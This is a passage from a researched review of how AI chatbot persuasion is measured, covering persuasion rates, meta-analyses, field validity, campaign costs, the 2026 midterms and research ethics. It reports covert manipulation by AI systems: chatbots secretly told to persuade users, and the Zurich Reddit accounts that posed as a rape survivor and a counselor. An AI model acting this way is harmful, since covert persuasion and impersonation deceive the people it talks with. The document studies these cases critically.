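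It also depends on how many people already agreed, since a message can't convert someone who is already a supporter. The persuasion rate tries to correct for this by estimating what share of the people who weren't already persuaded changed their behavior because of the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare studies of voters, shoppers and donors:

Persuasion rate = (y₁ − y₀) / (e₁ − e₀) × 1/(1 − y)

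Here y₁ and y₀ are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the persuader wants, and e₁ and e₀ are the shares that received the message. The last term, y, is the share that would have done it without any message. Researchers usually substitute y₀ for it. In the invented example, everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group talked with the persuasive chatbot, so the rate is 0.08/0.52 = 15%.

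The adjustment for exposure can make a small effect look large. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a mailer raises turnout by 1 percentage point. If it reached 10% of people, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50%. Often nobody knows how many people saw a message. *Blameocracy* (2025), which studies political rhetoric and donations, reports a persuasion rate of 0.94% if the message reached everyone and about 9.45% if it reached a tenth of people.

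Correcting for people who already agree can reverse the ranking of two effects. In one experiment that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, a clothing company sent some customers 17 catalogs instead of 12. The extra catalogs raised the share who bought something by 2.8 percentage points among infrequent customers and 2.3 among frequent ones. But 67% of the frequent customers would have bought something anyway, compared with 34% of the infrequent ones. The persuasion rate, which counts only the people who would not have bought anyway, was therefore higher for frequent customers (7.0%) than for infrequent ones (4.3%).

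*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) shows that the rate is the actual share of people persuaded only if the message pushes nobody in the opposite direction and if everyone in the treatment group, but nobody in the control group, receives it. Suppose the chatbot won over 12% of participants and lost 4% who would otherwise have been supporters. The net gain is still 8 percentage points and the formula still gives 15%. But of every 100 participants, 52 weren't already supporters, and the chatbot persuaded 12 of them, or 23%.

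When only some people see a message, the usual formula can give a rate above 100%. If the mailer had reached 4% of people instead of 10%, the rate would be 125%. This can happen when the people who read the mailer are unusually easy to influence. If none of them would otherwise have voted, the mailer persuaded one in four of them. In that case, the formula gives 125% because it is based on the wrong assumption that 80% of them would have voted anyway.

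*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) distinguishes this rate from a "backward" one, which divides the same effect by the share who agree after the message. In the invented example, the backward rate is 8/56, which means the chatbot caused about 14% of the support in the treatment group.

The invented chatbot's persuasion rate of 15% is close to the 15.6% that DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate for door-to-door canvassing in a 1998 election in New Haven. But the two rates measure very different outcomes, since the canvassers got people to vote, while the chatbot changed an answer people gave in a survey minutes later.

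### "Twice as persuasive" and "half of opponents converted"

The percentage by which one persuader outperforms another depends heavily on the size of the weaker one's effect. A chatbot with an effect of 7 points is 75% more persuasive than a message with an effect of 4 points and 600% more persuasive than one with an effect of 1 point, although the gap only doubles, from 3 points to 6.

A ratio is also uncertain when its denominator is small. If the message's effect of 1 point has a standard error of 0.8, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6 points. If the true effect is 2.6 points, the chatbot is 2.7 times as persuasive as the message, but as the effect shrinks toward zero, the ratio grows without limit. The difference in points, with its own confidence interval, is safer to report.

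Ratios of opponents converted can mislead too, because some opponents would have switched sides anyway. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert humans, 48% of opponents switched with the AI and 24% to 34% with the human persuaders, so the AI's rate was 1.4 to 2 times as high. But if, say, 15% would have switched after a neutral chat, the AI persuaded 33% and the humans 9% to 19%, which makes the AI's rate 1.7 to 3.7 times as high. Subtracting the control group's switchers doesn't change the gaps in percentage points, but it can greatly change the ratios.

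### Comparing an effect from one study with an effect from another

Before comparing effects from two studies, a reader should check that:

- both use the same metric, or report enough to convert one into the other
- both use the same kind of control
- both measured opinions after the same delay
- the participants started with similar opinions
- both give confidence intervals, so that a chance difference doesn't pass for a real one

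The easiest way to meet these conditions is to test everything being compared in one experiment. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* did this with 25,982 US adults, who read a message written by one of 24 language models, a message written by human researchers, or no message. The researchers calculated every effect as a difference from the same control group.

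Comparisons between chatbots and political advertisements often fail these checks. Petrova (2025) writes in *AI can change political opinions*, an article on the news site PsyPost, that chatbots often outperform television advertisements. A stronger version of the claim is that chatbots are several times as persuasive. Chen et al. point out that the advertisement figures in Lin et al. and Argyle et al. come from earlier experiments with different participants and settings.

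This invented example shows how such a comparison can turn a modest advantage into a huge one.

| What is compared | Chatbot | Advertisement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both against a neutral control, measured immediately | 3 points | 2 points | 1.5 |
| The chatbot's effect is the gap between people who met opposing chatbots | 6 points | 2 points | 3 |
| The same, but the advertisement study waited a month and 40% of its effect remained | 6 points | 0.8 points | 7.5 |

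The problem in the second row is a risk with the election study by Lin and colleagues, which compared voters who talked to bots arguing for opposing sides. If both bots were equally persuasive, a reader would have to halve the study's effects before comparing them with those of an advertisement tested against a neutral video.

In Chen and colleagues' own results on college tuition, the newer models' effect was 1.5 times that of a video. On the minimum wage, it was 1.4 times that of the borrowed advertisement, or 2.3 times after reweighting, so neither result supports the description "several times over".

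Comparisons between studies are still useful as a rough guide if researchers state the limits of those comparisons. The petition researchers reviewed other randomized experiments on petition signing and found that their AI's effects were similar to or larger than many of the effects of canvassing and direct messages. All of these studies measured the same kind of action, but the researchers note that the studies varied considerably and that a conversation with an AI is a different kind of treatment from the others.

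### Pooling studies of AI and human persuasion

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into a weighted average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that directly compared AI with human persuasion and had 17,422 participants in total.

| What the AI did | Models | Outcome | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for answers in a quiz | Claude 3 family | Answers chosen | 1 |
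| Discussed political issues | Claude 3 family | Opinions | 2 |
| Debated people, with or without personal information about them | GPT-4 | Opinions | 2 |
| Wrote stories about health | GPT-4 | Policy support, intentions | 2 |
| Wrote propaganda | GPT-3 | Agreement | 1 |
| Wrote messages in favor of vaccination | GPT-3 | Ratings of the messages | 2 |
| Wrote messages about policies | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Policy support | 2 |

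On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 SDs, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 30, that is 0.6 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 2.8. Any average difference across these studies was therefore small.

AI messages can persuade people even when the difference between their effect and that of human messages is near zero. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, one of the pooled studies, AI-written messages typically raised support for a policy by 2 to 4 points out of 100 compared with neutral text. Messages by ordinary people raised support by about as much, so the study contributed a difference near zero between AI and human messages.

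AI and humans can differ in persuasiveness in particular situations even when the average difference between them is close to zero. If AI beat ordinary people by 5 points in one study and lost to professionals by 5 points in another, the average would be zero. The meta-analysis found an I² of 76%, which means about three quarters of the variation between the estimates reflects real differences rather than chance.

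I² doesn't show how large those differences are. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, recommend a prediction interval, the range that should contain the true effect in 95% of comparable studies:

Prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the SD of the true effects across studies, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is about 2.2 for 12 estimates. The meta-analysis doesn't report the prediction interval, but the published figures allow a rough calculation. The width of the confidence interval implies an SE of 0.036, and if all the estimates have similar weight, τ is about 0.11. The prediction interval then runs from about −0.23 to 0.27 SDs.

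In the units of the invented example, a comparable study could find anything from a 7-point advantage for humans to an 8-point advantage for AI. Siemens and colleagues also suggest reporting the share of studies in which the effect exceeds a meaningful threshold. By the same rough calculation, AI would have an advantage of more than 3 points in about a quarter of comparable studies, and humans would in about a sixth. These figures are uncertain because 12 estimates are too few to measure τ precisely.

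### What explained the differences between studies

The researchers tested whether the type of AI model, the subject or the format (conversation or single message) explained the variation. None was significant on its own, but a statistical model with all three explained 82% of the variation. In this combined model, results favored AI more in conversations than in single messages, and more on health than on politics.

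That model estimates six numbers from 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit chance patterns. The factors also overlap, since every Claude study used conversations and every GPT-3 study used single messages. The combined model predicts an AI advantage of 0.44 SDs for its baseline, GPT-4 holding conversations about health, but none of the seven studies tested that combination. It also implies that GPT-3 does better than GPT-4 when the other factors are equal, which is hard to believe.

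### Missing studies and newer models

Publication bias occurs when striking results are more likely to be published than dull ones. Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so when this bias is present, the published small studies tend to show unusually large effects. Egger's test detected that pattern (p = 0.018), but another method, trim-and-fill, estimated that no studies were missing. The researchers think the bias is probably low and point to one small study in which GPT-4 did unusually well when given personal information about its opponents. The estimates are too few and too varied for either method to be conclusive. If studies in which AI lost went unpublished, the true average would be below 0.02.

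*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) used a system of AI agents to redo the meta-analysis in July 2026. The system pooled 20 estimates from eight studies and found a clear AI advantage of 0.143 SDs (confidence interval 0.059 to 0.226), whereas the original found no significant difference. The paper describes the two results as close because the averages differ by less than 0.20 SDs, but 0.20 SDs is 6 points in the invented example, nearly the chatbot's whole effect. The system's research question also allowed controls other than human-written messages, and the system wrongly included a study of which messages people preferred.

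The release of newer models is a stronger reason not to apply the original average to current AI. The search behind that average ended in May 2025, and five of its 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In the later comparison with expert humans, AI's advantage was 4.1 to 8.2 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the group of human persuaders. If the SD in that comparison was also about 30 points, this advantage equals 0.14 to 0.27 SDs, which is well above the pooled average but within the rough prediction interval.

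## Whether survey results predict persuasion in ordinary life

Political scientists compared persuasion in surveys with persuasion in real campaigns long before there were persuasive chatbots. The most direct method is a field experiment, in which researchers randomly choose which voters a real campaign contacts and later ask both contacted and uncontacted voters whom they support. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) analyzed 49 such experiments. In general elections, the average effect of letters, phone calls and visits on people's choice of candidate was zero.

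Forty of the experiments already existed, and Kalla and Broockman ran the other nine with Working America, an organization that canvasses door to door. These nine increased the statistical evidence on personal contact about tenfold, and their average effect was also zero. The researchers' best guess for television and online advertising is also zero, though they have less evidence for it.

This result can't be due to rival campaigns canceling each other out, which is a common explanation for such results. The voters the campaign contacted were chosen at random, and its opponents didn't know who they were, so any reply from the other side would have reached contacted and uncontacted voters equally.

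Campaign contact many months before a general election often persuaded voters at first, but the effect faded before election day, and the same tactics usually stopped working as the election approached. Campaigns also had meaningful effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the end of a general election, voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember, and their party loyalty outweighs most other considerations.

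Most surveys on AI persuasion resemble these exceptions because they usually ask about a policy instead of a candidate and measure opinions within minutes. AI could therefore shift a policy rating by 9 points and still have no effect on the vote for president. When Lin and colleagues asked Americans about the 2024 presidential race, stated votes differed by only 2 to 3 percentage points between people who had talked with opposing bots.

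### The same facts in a survey and in the news

Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, tested whether a survey experiment could predict how the public responds to a real event. In March 2007, two survey firms had randomly chosen Americans read a passage saying that the trust fund of Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, would run out in 2018, and then answer questions about Medicare. In late April, the program's trustees issued a warning about its finances, and the media reported much the same facts as the passage. The firms then put the same questions to people who hadn't read the passage. Barabas and Jerit made a similar comparison in 2008, when the government introduced a new citizenship test.

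Reading the facts in a survey increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes. The real announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. They affected only people likely to have seen the coverage, and that effect was smaller than in the survey and sometimes in the opposite direction.

To estimate the effect on people who saw the coverage, the researchers calculated

Effect of the coverage = change among people with high news exposure − change among people with low exposure

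Suppose the share of people who think Medicare is in trouble rises by 6 percentage points in the high-exposure group and 4 in the other. The estimated effect of the coverage is then only 2 points, since something else seems to have changed views in both groups. This estimate is less reliable than the one from the survey experiment, because people who follow the news closely might have changed their views differently even without the coverage. The delays also differed, with people in the survey experiment answering right after reading and the later interviews taking place between three days and about three weeks after the announcement.

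Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) made a closer comparison by randomly assigning registered voters in one city to either a laboratory or a field experiment, both using newspaper content. The effects were significantly larger in the laboratory, especially on opinions with an obvious link to what people had read. But some evidence suggested that the gap narrowed when the delay between reading and answering was similar in both settings. Part of the apparent difference between experiments and ordinary life may therefore be due to timing.

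Results from the two settings can also agree on which treatments work best. In 2015, Alexander Coppock and Donald Green reanalyzed parallel lab and field experiments. They found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of results, but warned that selective reporting could have distorted it. A high correlation doesn't mean the effects are the same size. If three messages move opinions by 4, 7 and 10 points in a survey and by 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5 points in a campaign, the correlation is perfect, but the survey overstates every effect by a factor of 20.

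### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Apart from a covert experiment on Reddit, which the next section covers, most experiments on AI persuasion have used forced exposure. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people as they used a chatbot over eight weeks. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three conditions:

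- an unmodified chatbot
- a chatbot that argued by stealth against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one conversation that was openly persuasive

| Treatment | Effect on attitudes | Effect on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 SDs | 1 percentage point |
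| One overt conversation | 0.36 SDs | 21 percentage points |

If ratings had an SD of 30, as in the invented example, stealth persuasion would have moved them by about 1 point on a 100-point scale, and the overt conversation by about 11. The overt conversation was therefore roughly as persuasive as those in the *Levers* study, which moved ratings by 9.4 points, so it is unlikely that stealth persuasion failed because the participants were unusually stubborn.

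The true stealth effect could be zero. If the three groups were the same size, nobody dropped out, and people's first and last answers correlated at 0.7, its 95% confidence interval would run from just below zero to about 0.1 standard deviations. Even the top of that range is about a quarter of the overt effect.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force people to take part in overt persuasion. The experiment supports this for a chatbot that waits for a topic to come up. A developer who secretly instructed a chatbot to persuade users this way would care about the average effect across all users, including those who never mention the policy, and that average was tiny. But the tenfold gap between the effects of the overt and stealth treatments doesn't show that people are ten times harder to persuade in ordinary life, because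 the treatments differed in several ways.

How often the policy came up probably matters most. People who never mentioned it never met a stealth argument, so they should have answered like the people with an unmodified chatbot. In that case,

Effect on people who met an argument = average effect / share of people who met one

| Share who met a stealth argument | Implied effect on them |
|---|---|
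| 100% | 0.034 SDs |
| 50% | 0.07 SDs |
| 25% | 0.14 SDs |
| 10% | 0.34 SDs |

If only a tenth of the participants encountered a stealth argument, those arguments were about as persuasive as the overt conversation. The risk from this chatbot would still be small, but it would grow if people discussed politics with chatbots more often or if the chatbot raised the subject itself.

A chatbot also can't argue as hard when it has to hide that it is trying to persuade. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment on book choices, telling the chatbot to be subtle and hide its intent reduced its effect by about 60%. People may also pay less attention to a hidden argument. Someone who wants help with a household budget can skim past a remark about taxes, but in an overt conversation the argument is the main subject.

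Some of the stealth arguments could have been weeks old by the end of the eight weeks. In earlier follow-ups, 36% to 57% of an effect remained after about a month, so a delay of that length would reduce an effect of 0.36 SDs to between 0.13 and 0.21. If participants answered soon after the overt conversation, delay could explain part of the tenfold gap, but not all of it.

Part of the overt conversation's measured effect may also be a demand effect. Unlike the other differences, this would make the 0.36 too high even for the people who had the conversation.

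Together, these differences could account for the whole gap. Suppose stealth arguments reach 40% of people, have 40% of the strength of overt ones because they are subtle, and lose 40% of their effect before the final survey. The average effect would be

0.36 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.60 ≈ 0.035 SDs

This is almost exactly what Kalla found. The percentages are illustrative, but they show that the result is possible even if surveys correctly measure how people respond to an argument they have read.

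Researchers could separate some of these explanations with records of the conversations. Until a person first mentions the policy, the stealth chatbot behaves just like the unmodified one, so the treatment can't affect who mentions it. Comparing only the people in each group who mentioned the policy would preserve the randomization and show how persuasive the stealth arguments were. To account for the delay, researchers could survey the overt group again several weeks after the conversation.

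The experiment covered one economic policy, and other topics may come up more often. Even a tiny effect could matter for a chatbot with enough users. Chen and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had a combined 121 million daily users in March 2025. A shift of 1 percentage point among those users would be about 1.2 million people, although they were customers of several companies. Such a shift would change overall public opinion only if the chatbot pushed everyone in the same direction, whereas Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought.

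### What it costs to get a conversation

Overt persuasion works well once it starts, so its effect depends largely on how many people a campaign can get to take part. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, but the experiment began with people who were already in the chat.

In the Meta campaign described earlier, 8,253 people saw Chen and colleagues' $1 offer. Of these, 102 (1.2%) wrote to the chatbot, and 73 wrote at least two messages. An earlier advertisement without payment reached 14,523 accounts and got 650 clicks, but only 55 people (0.4% of those reached) wrote to the chatbot. A political campaign might get fewer responses, because a university ran these advertisements and people tend to respond more to universities.

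The researchers used such figures to estimate the cost of persuading one voter:

Cost per persuaded voter = cost of exposing one person / (survey effect × share of the effect that survives outside the survey)

They used 5 percentage points for the survey effect, which is about the effect the chatbot and the three-minute video each had after five weeks, averaged across the three statements about immigrants' access to college benefits.

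Campaign practitioners said that showing someone an advertisement on YouTube cost about $0.05. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain a day later if it were an advertisement that viewers couldn't skip. The median guess was 14%, but the guesses ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest guess, which gives a cost of $0.05/(0.05 × 0.01) = $100 per persuaded voter.

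A conversation on Prolific cost $2.39, including the participant's payment and the platform's fee. For this estimate, the researchers assumed that the whole effect would persist, which gives $2.39/0.05 = $48 per person persuaded. Recruiting people through Meta raised that figure to $53 with the $1 payment and $74 without it.

Chen and colleagues state both assumptions, but both make chatbots look cheaper relative to advertisements, and people can easily quote the final figures without mentioning the assumptions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites a range of $48 to $75 against $100 as a sign that AI persuasion is now cheap, though Simon mainly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

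This table applies the same range of survival rates to advertisements and chatbots.

| Share of the effect that survives | YouTube advertisement | Chat through Prolific | Chat through unpaid Meta advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 | $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 | $526 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $80 | $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 | $74 |

The published comparison uses the advertisement's cost from the top row and the chatbot's from the bottom row. Within any single row, a chat through Prolific costs about 48 times as much as the advertisement. Even if chatbots keep their whole effect outside the survey, they are cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of theirs.

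Assuming that both keep the same share of their survey effect probably underestimates chatbots, because someone who chooses to reply to a chatbot is paying attention, while someone waiting for a YouTube video can look away. Newer models are also more persuasive. In the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, they had 1.5 times the effect of a campaign video on one issue. Even if chatbots had 1.5 times the survey effect and kept three times as large a share of it, the advertisement would still be about 11 times cheaper.

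The assumptions also affect how many people each method could persuade in total. Chen and colleagues estimate that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them. Using the experts' median of 14% instead of 1% raises that number to 294,000. Showing the $1 offer to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 people if the chatbot kept its whole effect, but about 8,000 if it kept 14%.

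These "votes" are answers to survey questions about college benefits. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect for candidates in a general election is zero, so the formula would divide by zero and give no finite cost per vote.

Nearly all of the chatbot's cost came from recruiting people. Running the model cost about $0.05 per conversation, the same as showing one advertisement. If people started the conversations themselves, persuading them through a chatbot would cost about as much as advertising in every row of the table.

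### AI in the 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, some campaigns texted voters to try to start conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using language models, loaded with approved material, that could hold thousands of conversations a day. The models recorded what voters cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds. A Republican strategist says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that in almost all cases, a person writes and sends the first text and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

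The available figures suggest that few people replied:

- Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%, the group said in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).
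- Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 for every 100 texts.
- One midterm campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, who cites CBS News.

Vector Political also said that 5–10% of people respond to its texts. That rate could be consistent with its totals if each person received several texts, or if many replies were too short to count as conversations. Of the people who engaged, 10–20% exchanged ten or more texts. These figures come from campaigns and companies that want the technology to look successful, so the true reply rates are unlikely to be much higher.

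If 1% of people reply and the conversation moves them by 7 points, the average effect across everyone who gets a text is 0.07 points. Even this assumes the text has no effect on people who ignore it. One voter told NPR that she sometimes got five political texts a day and found them very annoying. If the text lowered support by 0.1 points among the 99% who didn't reply, the campaign would lose more support than it gained. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) argues that most research on AI persuasion makes participants see the persuasive material and leaves out whether people consider such outreach legitimate.

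Tadepalli also uses the midterm results as evidence that persuasion in studies doesn't carry over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. But Republicans lost badly, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if AI had been changing minds, Republicans should have done better than their polls.

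This is weak evidence about chatbots, because people don't converse with an AI-generated advertisement. Polls can miss for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. A party might also spend more because it expects to lose.

Even a very persuasive chatbot would not have had a noticeable effect on the election results. Suppose each of the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had a conversation as persuasive as the overt one in Kalla's experiment, which had an effect of 21 percentage points. The campaign would have gained about 2,100 votes, or 0.2% of the people it texted. Taylor won easily and would almost certainly have won without those votes. The midterm results are evidence against the idea that AI has already moved whole electorates by 5 or 10 points toward the side that uses it more, but not against large effects on the few people who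 talk with a chatbot.

Tadepalli points to five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, none of which attracted much of a real audience. Because the operations failed to reach people, we can't tell from them whether the same text would have persuaded someone who read it.

Campaigns could measure the effect of AI texts by randomizing who gets them. But without a pretest, comparing everyone who got a text with everyone who didn't would require nearly a million survey answers in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points.

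A better method is to randomize after people reply. The software could send half of them to a persuasive chatbot and the other half to one that only answers practical questions, such as where to vote. Detecting a 7-point effect on a rating would take about 290 people per group without a pretest. Multiplying the measured effect by the reply rate would give the average effect on everyone who got a text, apart from any effect of the first message. But the results may stay private, because vendors told NPR that their clients weren't keen on publicity.

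### When voters start the conversation

Low reply rates matter less if voters go to chatbots on their own, because campaigns then don't have to pay for their attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a woman who asked Claude about the Los Angeles mayoral primary because she wanted to help stop the Republican candidate, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member.

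Advice is also most likely to matter on questions like hers. She was asking about a primary, where Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns can persuade people, and her dislike of Pratt didn't tell her which of the other two candidates to choose. A survey of attitudes might miss the effect of this advice entirely, since she could follow it without changing her opinion of any candidate.

The newsletter Anchor Change reports that one in five UK adults had used an AI chatbot or AI search service to find information about recent elections. If a conversation moved each of them by 7 points, the average effect across all adults would be 1.4 points, 20 times the effect of text messages that 1% of recipients answer.

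That calculation would greatly overstate the current effect, because many people only want facts and most answers probably don't argue for a candidate. Chatbots can still change votes by giving false information. According to the newsletter, the think tank Demos asked AI services about three Scottish constituencies and got misinformation, including wrong election dates, in response to 34% of its questions. Under O'Keefe's definition, this would be persuasion only if somebody intended it, but it could still affect whether people vote.

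Campaigns are also trying to influence chatbots' answers. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, says that candidates have more control over what chatbots say about them than they realize. A study covered in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* concluded that chatbots are more likely to describe a party's position coherently if the party presents it consistently in its own material, official records and the media. These sources suggest that campaigns can affect what chatbots say, but not that doing so wins votes.

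Kalla's experiment is only partly reassuring here. Its participants could bring up the policy whenever they liked, and eight weeks of stealth arguments still had little effect on average. But the stealth chatbot argued against a view that people already held. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has chosen to listen, may be undecided, and might vote the same day, before the effect fades. For these voters, the results of paid conversations may therefore be a better guide than the stealth result, if the chatbot takes a side.

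Researchers could measure the effect of ordinary chatbots on such voters by randomly inviting some people to consult one before an election. Suppose the invitation raises the share who do so from 20% to 50%, and the average rating of a ballot measure ends up 1.5 points higher in the invited group. If the invitation affects opinions only through the chatbot, then

Effect on people who consulted it because of the invitation = 1.5 / (0.50 − 0.20) = 5 points

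This would show how today's chatbots affect voters without deceiving them. Measuring how much a deliberately biased chatbot could sway them would require randomizing the advice itself, which is much harder to justify before a real election.

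## What consent and debriefing allow researchers to measure

The most realistic test of a persuasive chatbot is one that people don't know they are in. But research ethics generally requires informed consent, meaning that people know they are in a study and agree to take part. Researchers may sometimes withhold details or mislead participants, but they are expected to explain the deception afterwards, in a debriefing. Ethics committees, known in the US as institutional review boards, check these plans before a study begins. These protections can change the effect that researchers measure.

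### How consent changes the result

Consent affects who takes part. If the consent form says that an AI will try to change people's political views, people who are wary of AI may decline. If they would also have been harder to persuade, the study will overstate the chatbot's average effect.

A consent form also tells participants what to expect, and how much this matters depends on what it reveals. The AI label tested by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr probably made no difference because 98–99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, could tell they were talking with an AI. But telling participants the chatbot's goal on the consent form might halve its persuasive effect, as showing people its instructions did. Researchers therefore often ask for general consent and withhold the goal. The consent form in the *Levers* study mentioned a possible conversation with an AI, but not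 which side it would take.

Knowing that a conversation is part of a study could also make people less wary. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* suggests that the scientific setting of Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments may have made the chatbot seem more neutral. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented their chatbot as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and it was still very persuasive when people saw no disclosure. They had chosen issues on which people were easy to persuade, so their result doesn't rule out that seeming neutral makes a chatbot somewhat more persuasive.

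Limits on harm restrict what researchers can test. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst defines a low-risk study as one whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. A committee using this standard would probably reject a study of a chatbot that urges people in a mental health crisis to stop treatment, or one that pressures teenagers for weeks. Researchers can learn little about the size of those effects from experiments in which adults discuss tax policy for ten minutes.

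### What debriefing does to a follow-up

A debriefing may undo some of the effect that a follow-up is meant to measure. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 7 points, and half of that effect would fade within a month without a debriefing. If an immediate debriefing removes a fifth of the remainder, the follow-up will measure 7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.8 points. A campaign wouldn't debrief anyone, so its effect after a month would be 3.5 points. Participants in the *Levers* study read an explanation of the research right after the conversation, so the 36% to 42% of the effect that remained a month later may understate how much would last outside a study.

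It is uncertain how much a debriefing removes. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* describes the evidence as scant, even though US review boards require debriefings. The existing studies are mostly encouraging:

- Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, surveyed 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. False beliefs and memories had declined, and small effects on planned health behavior had disappeared. Everyone had received the debriefing, so ordinary forgetting may explain some of the decline.
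- In *Unringing the bell*, very few people still held a false memory or belief three days after the debriefing. Only 101 of the 123 participants responded, and the people who felt most aggrieved may have stayed away.
- Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020), in *Fool me twice*, surveyed 630 people again six months after a study with fabricated political stories. These people reported fewer false memories than new recruits did, even for fake stories they had never seen before.

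The last result is good for participants, but it is a problem for researchers who keep recruiting from the same panels, because people who have been debriefed several times may be harder to mislead than the general public.

All three studies involved false information, which a debriefing can correct, much as an AI's rebuttals reversed conspiracy beliefs in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. If a chatbot changes someone's view of the minimum wage with accurate arguments, a debriefing has no false belief to correct. Telling the person that the chatbot was one-sided may not be enough to undo the change. A meta-analysis described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Debunking Study Suggests Ways to Counter Misinformation and Correct ‘Fake News’* found that detailed counter-messages corrected misinformation better than labeling it wrong. For an opinion, the equivalent of a detailed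 counter-message is probably the other side's arguments.

Debriefings can also bias a study's results if they let people withdraw their data, which Hurst recommends when researchers haven't asked for consent. Like dropout, withdrawals distort the estimate if they differ between the groups, for instance because some people in the treatment group are angry at having changed their minds. Researchers should report how many people in each group withdrew.

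### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion without asking for consent. They used AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

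The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three randomly assigned conditions. In the first, the AI saw only the post. In the second, it also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another AI had inferred from up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, had a language model pick the best in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

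In some of the comments, the AI still posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. When the researchers instructed the AI to infer users' personal traits, they also told it, falsely, that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told users on April 26, in the post *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They wrote that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments and that they would have refused permission. They also said the ethics committee had authorized values-based arguments, and that the researchers had switched to personalized ones without consulting the committee again. They asked the university to apologize publicly and to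 advise against publication.

The university's ethics committee had warned beforehand that the study was "exceptionally challenging". It had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't legally binding. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities. It judged the risks minimal and said suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands.

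### What the deltas show

| Who wrote the comment | Share that received a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with inferred personal traits | 18.0% | 13–25% |
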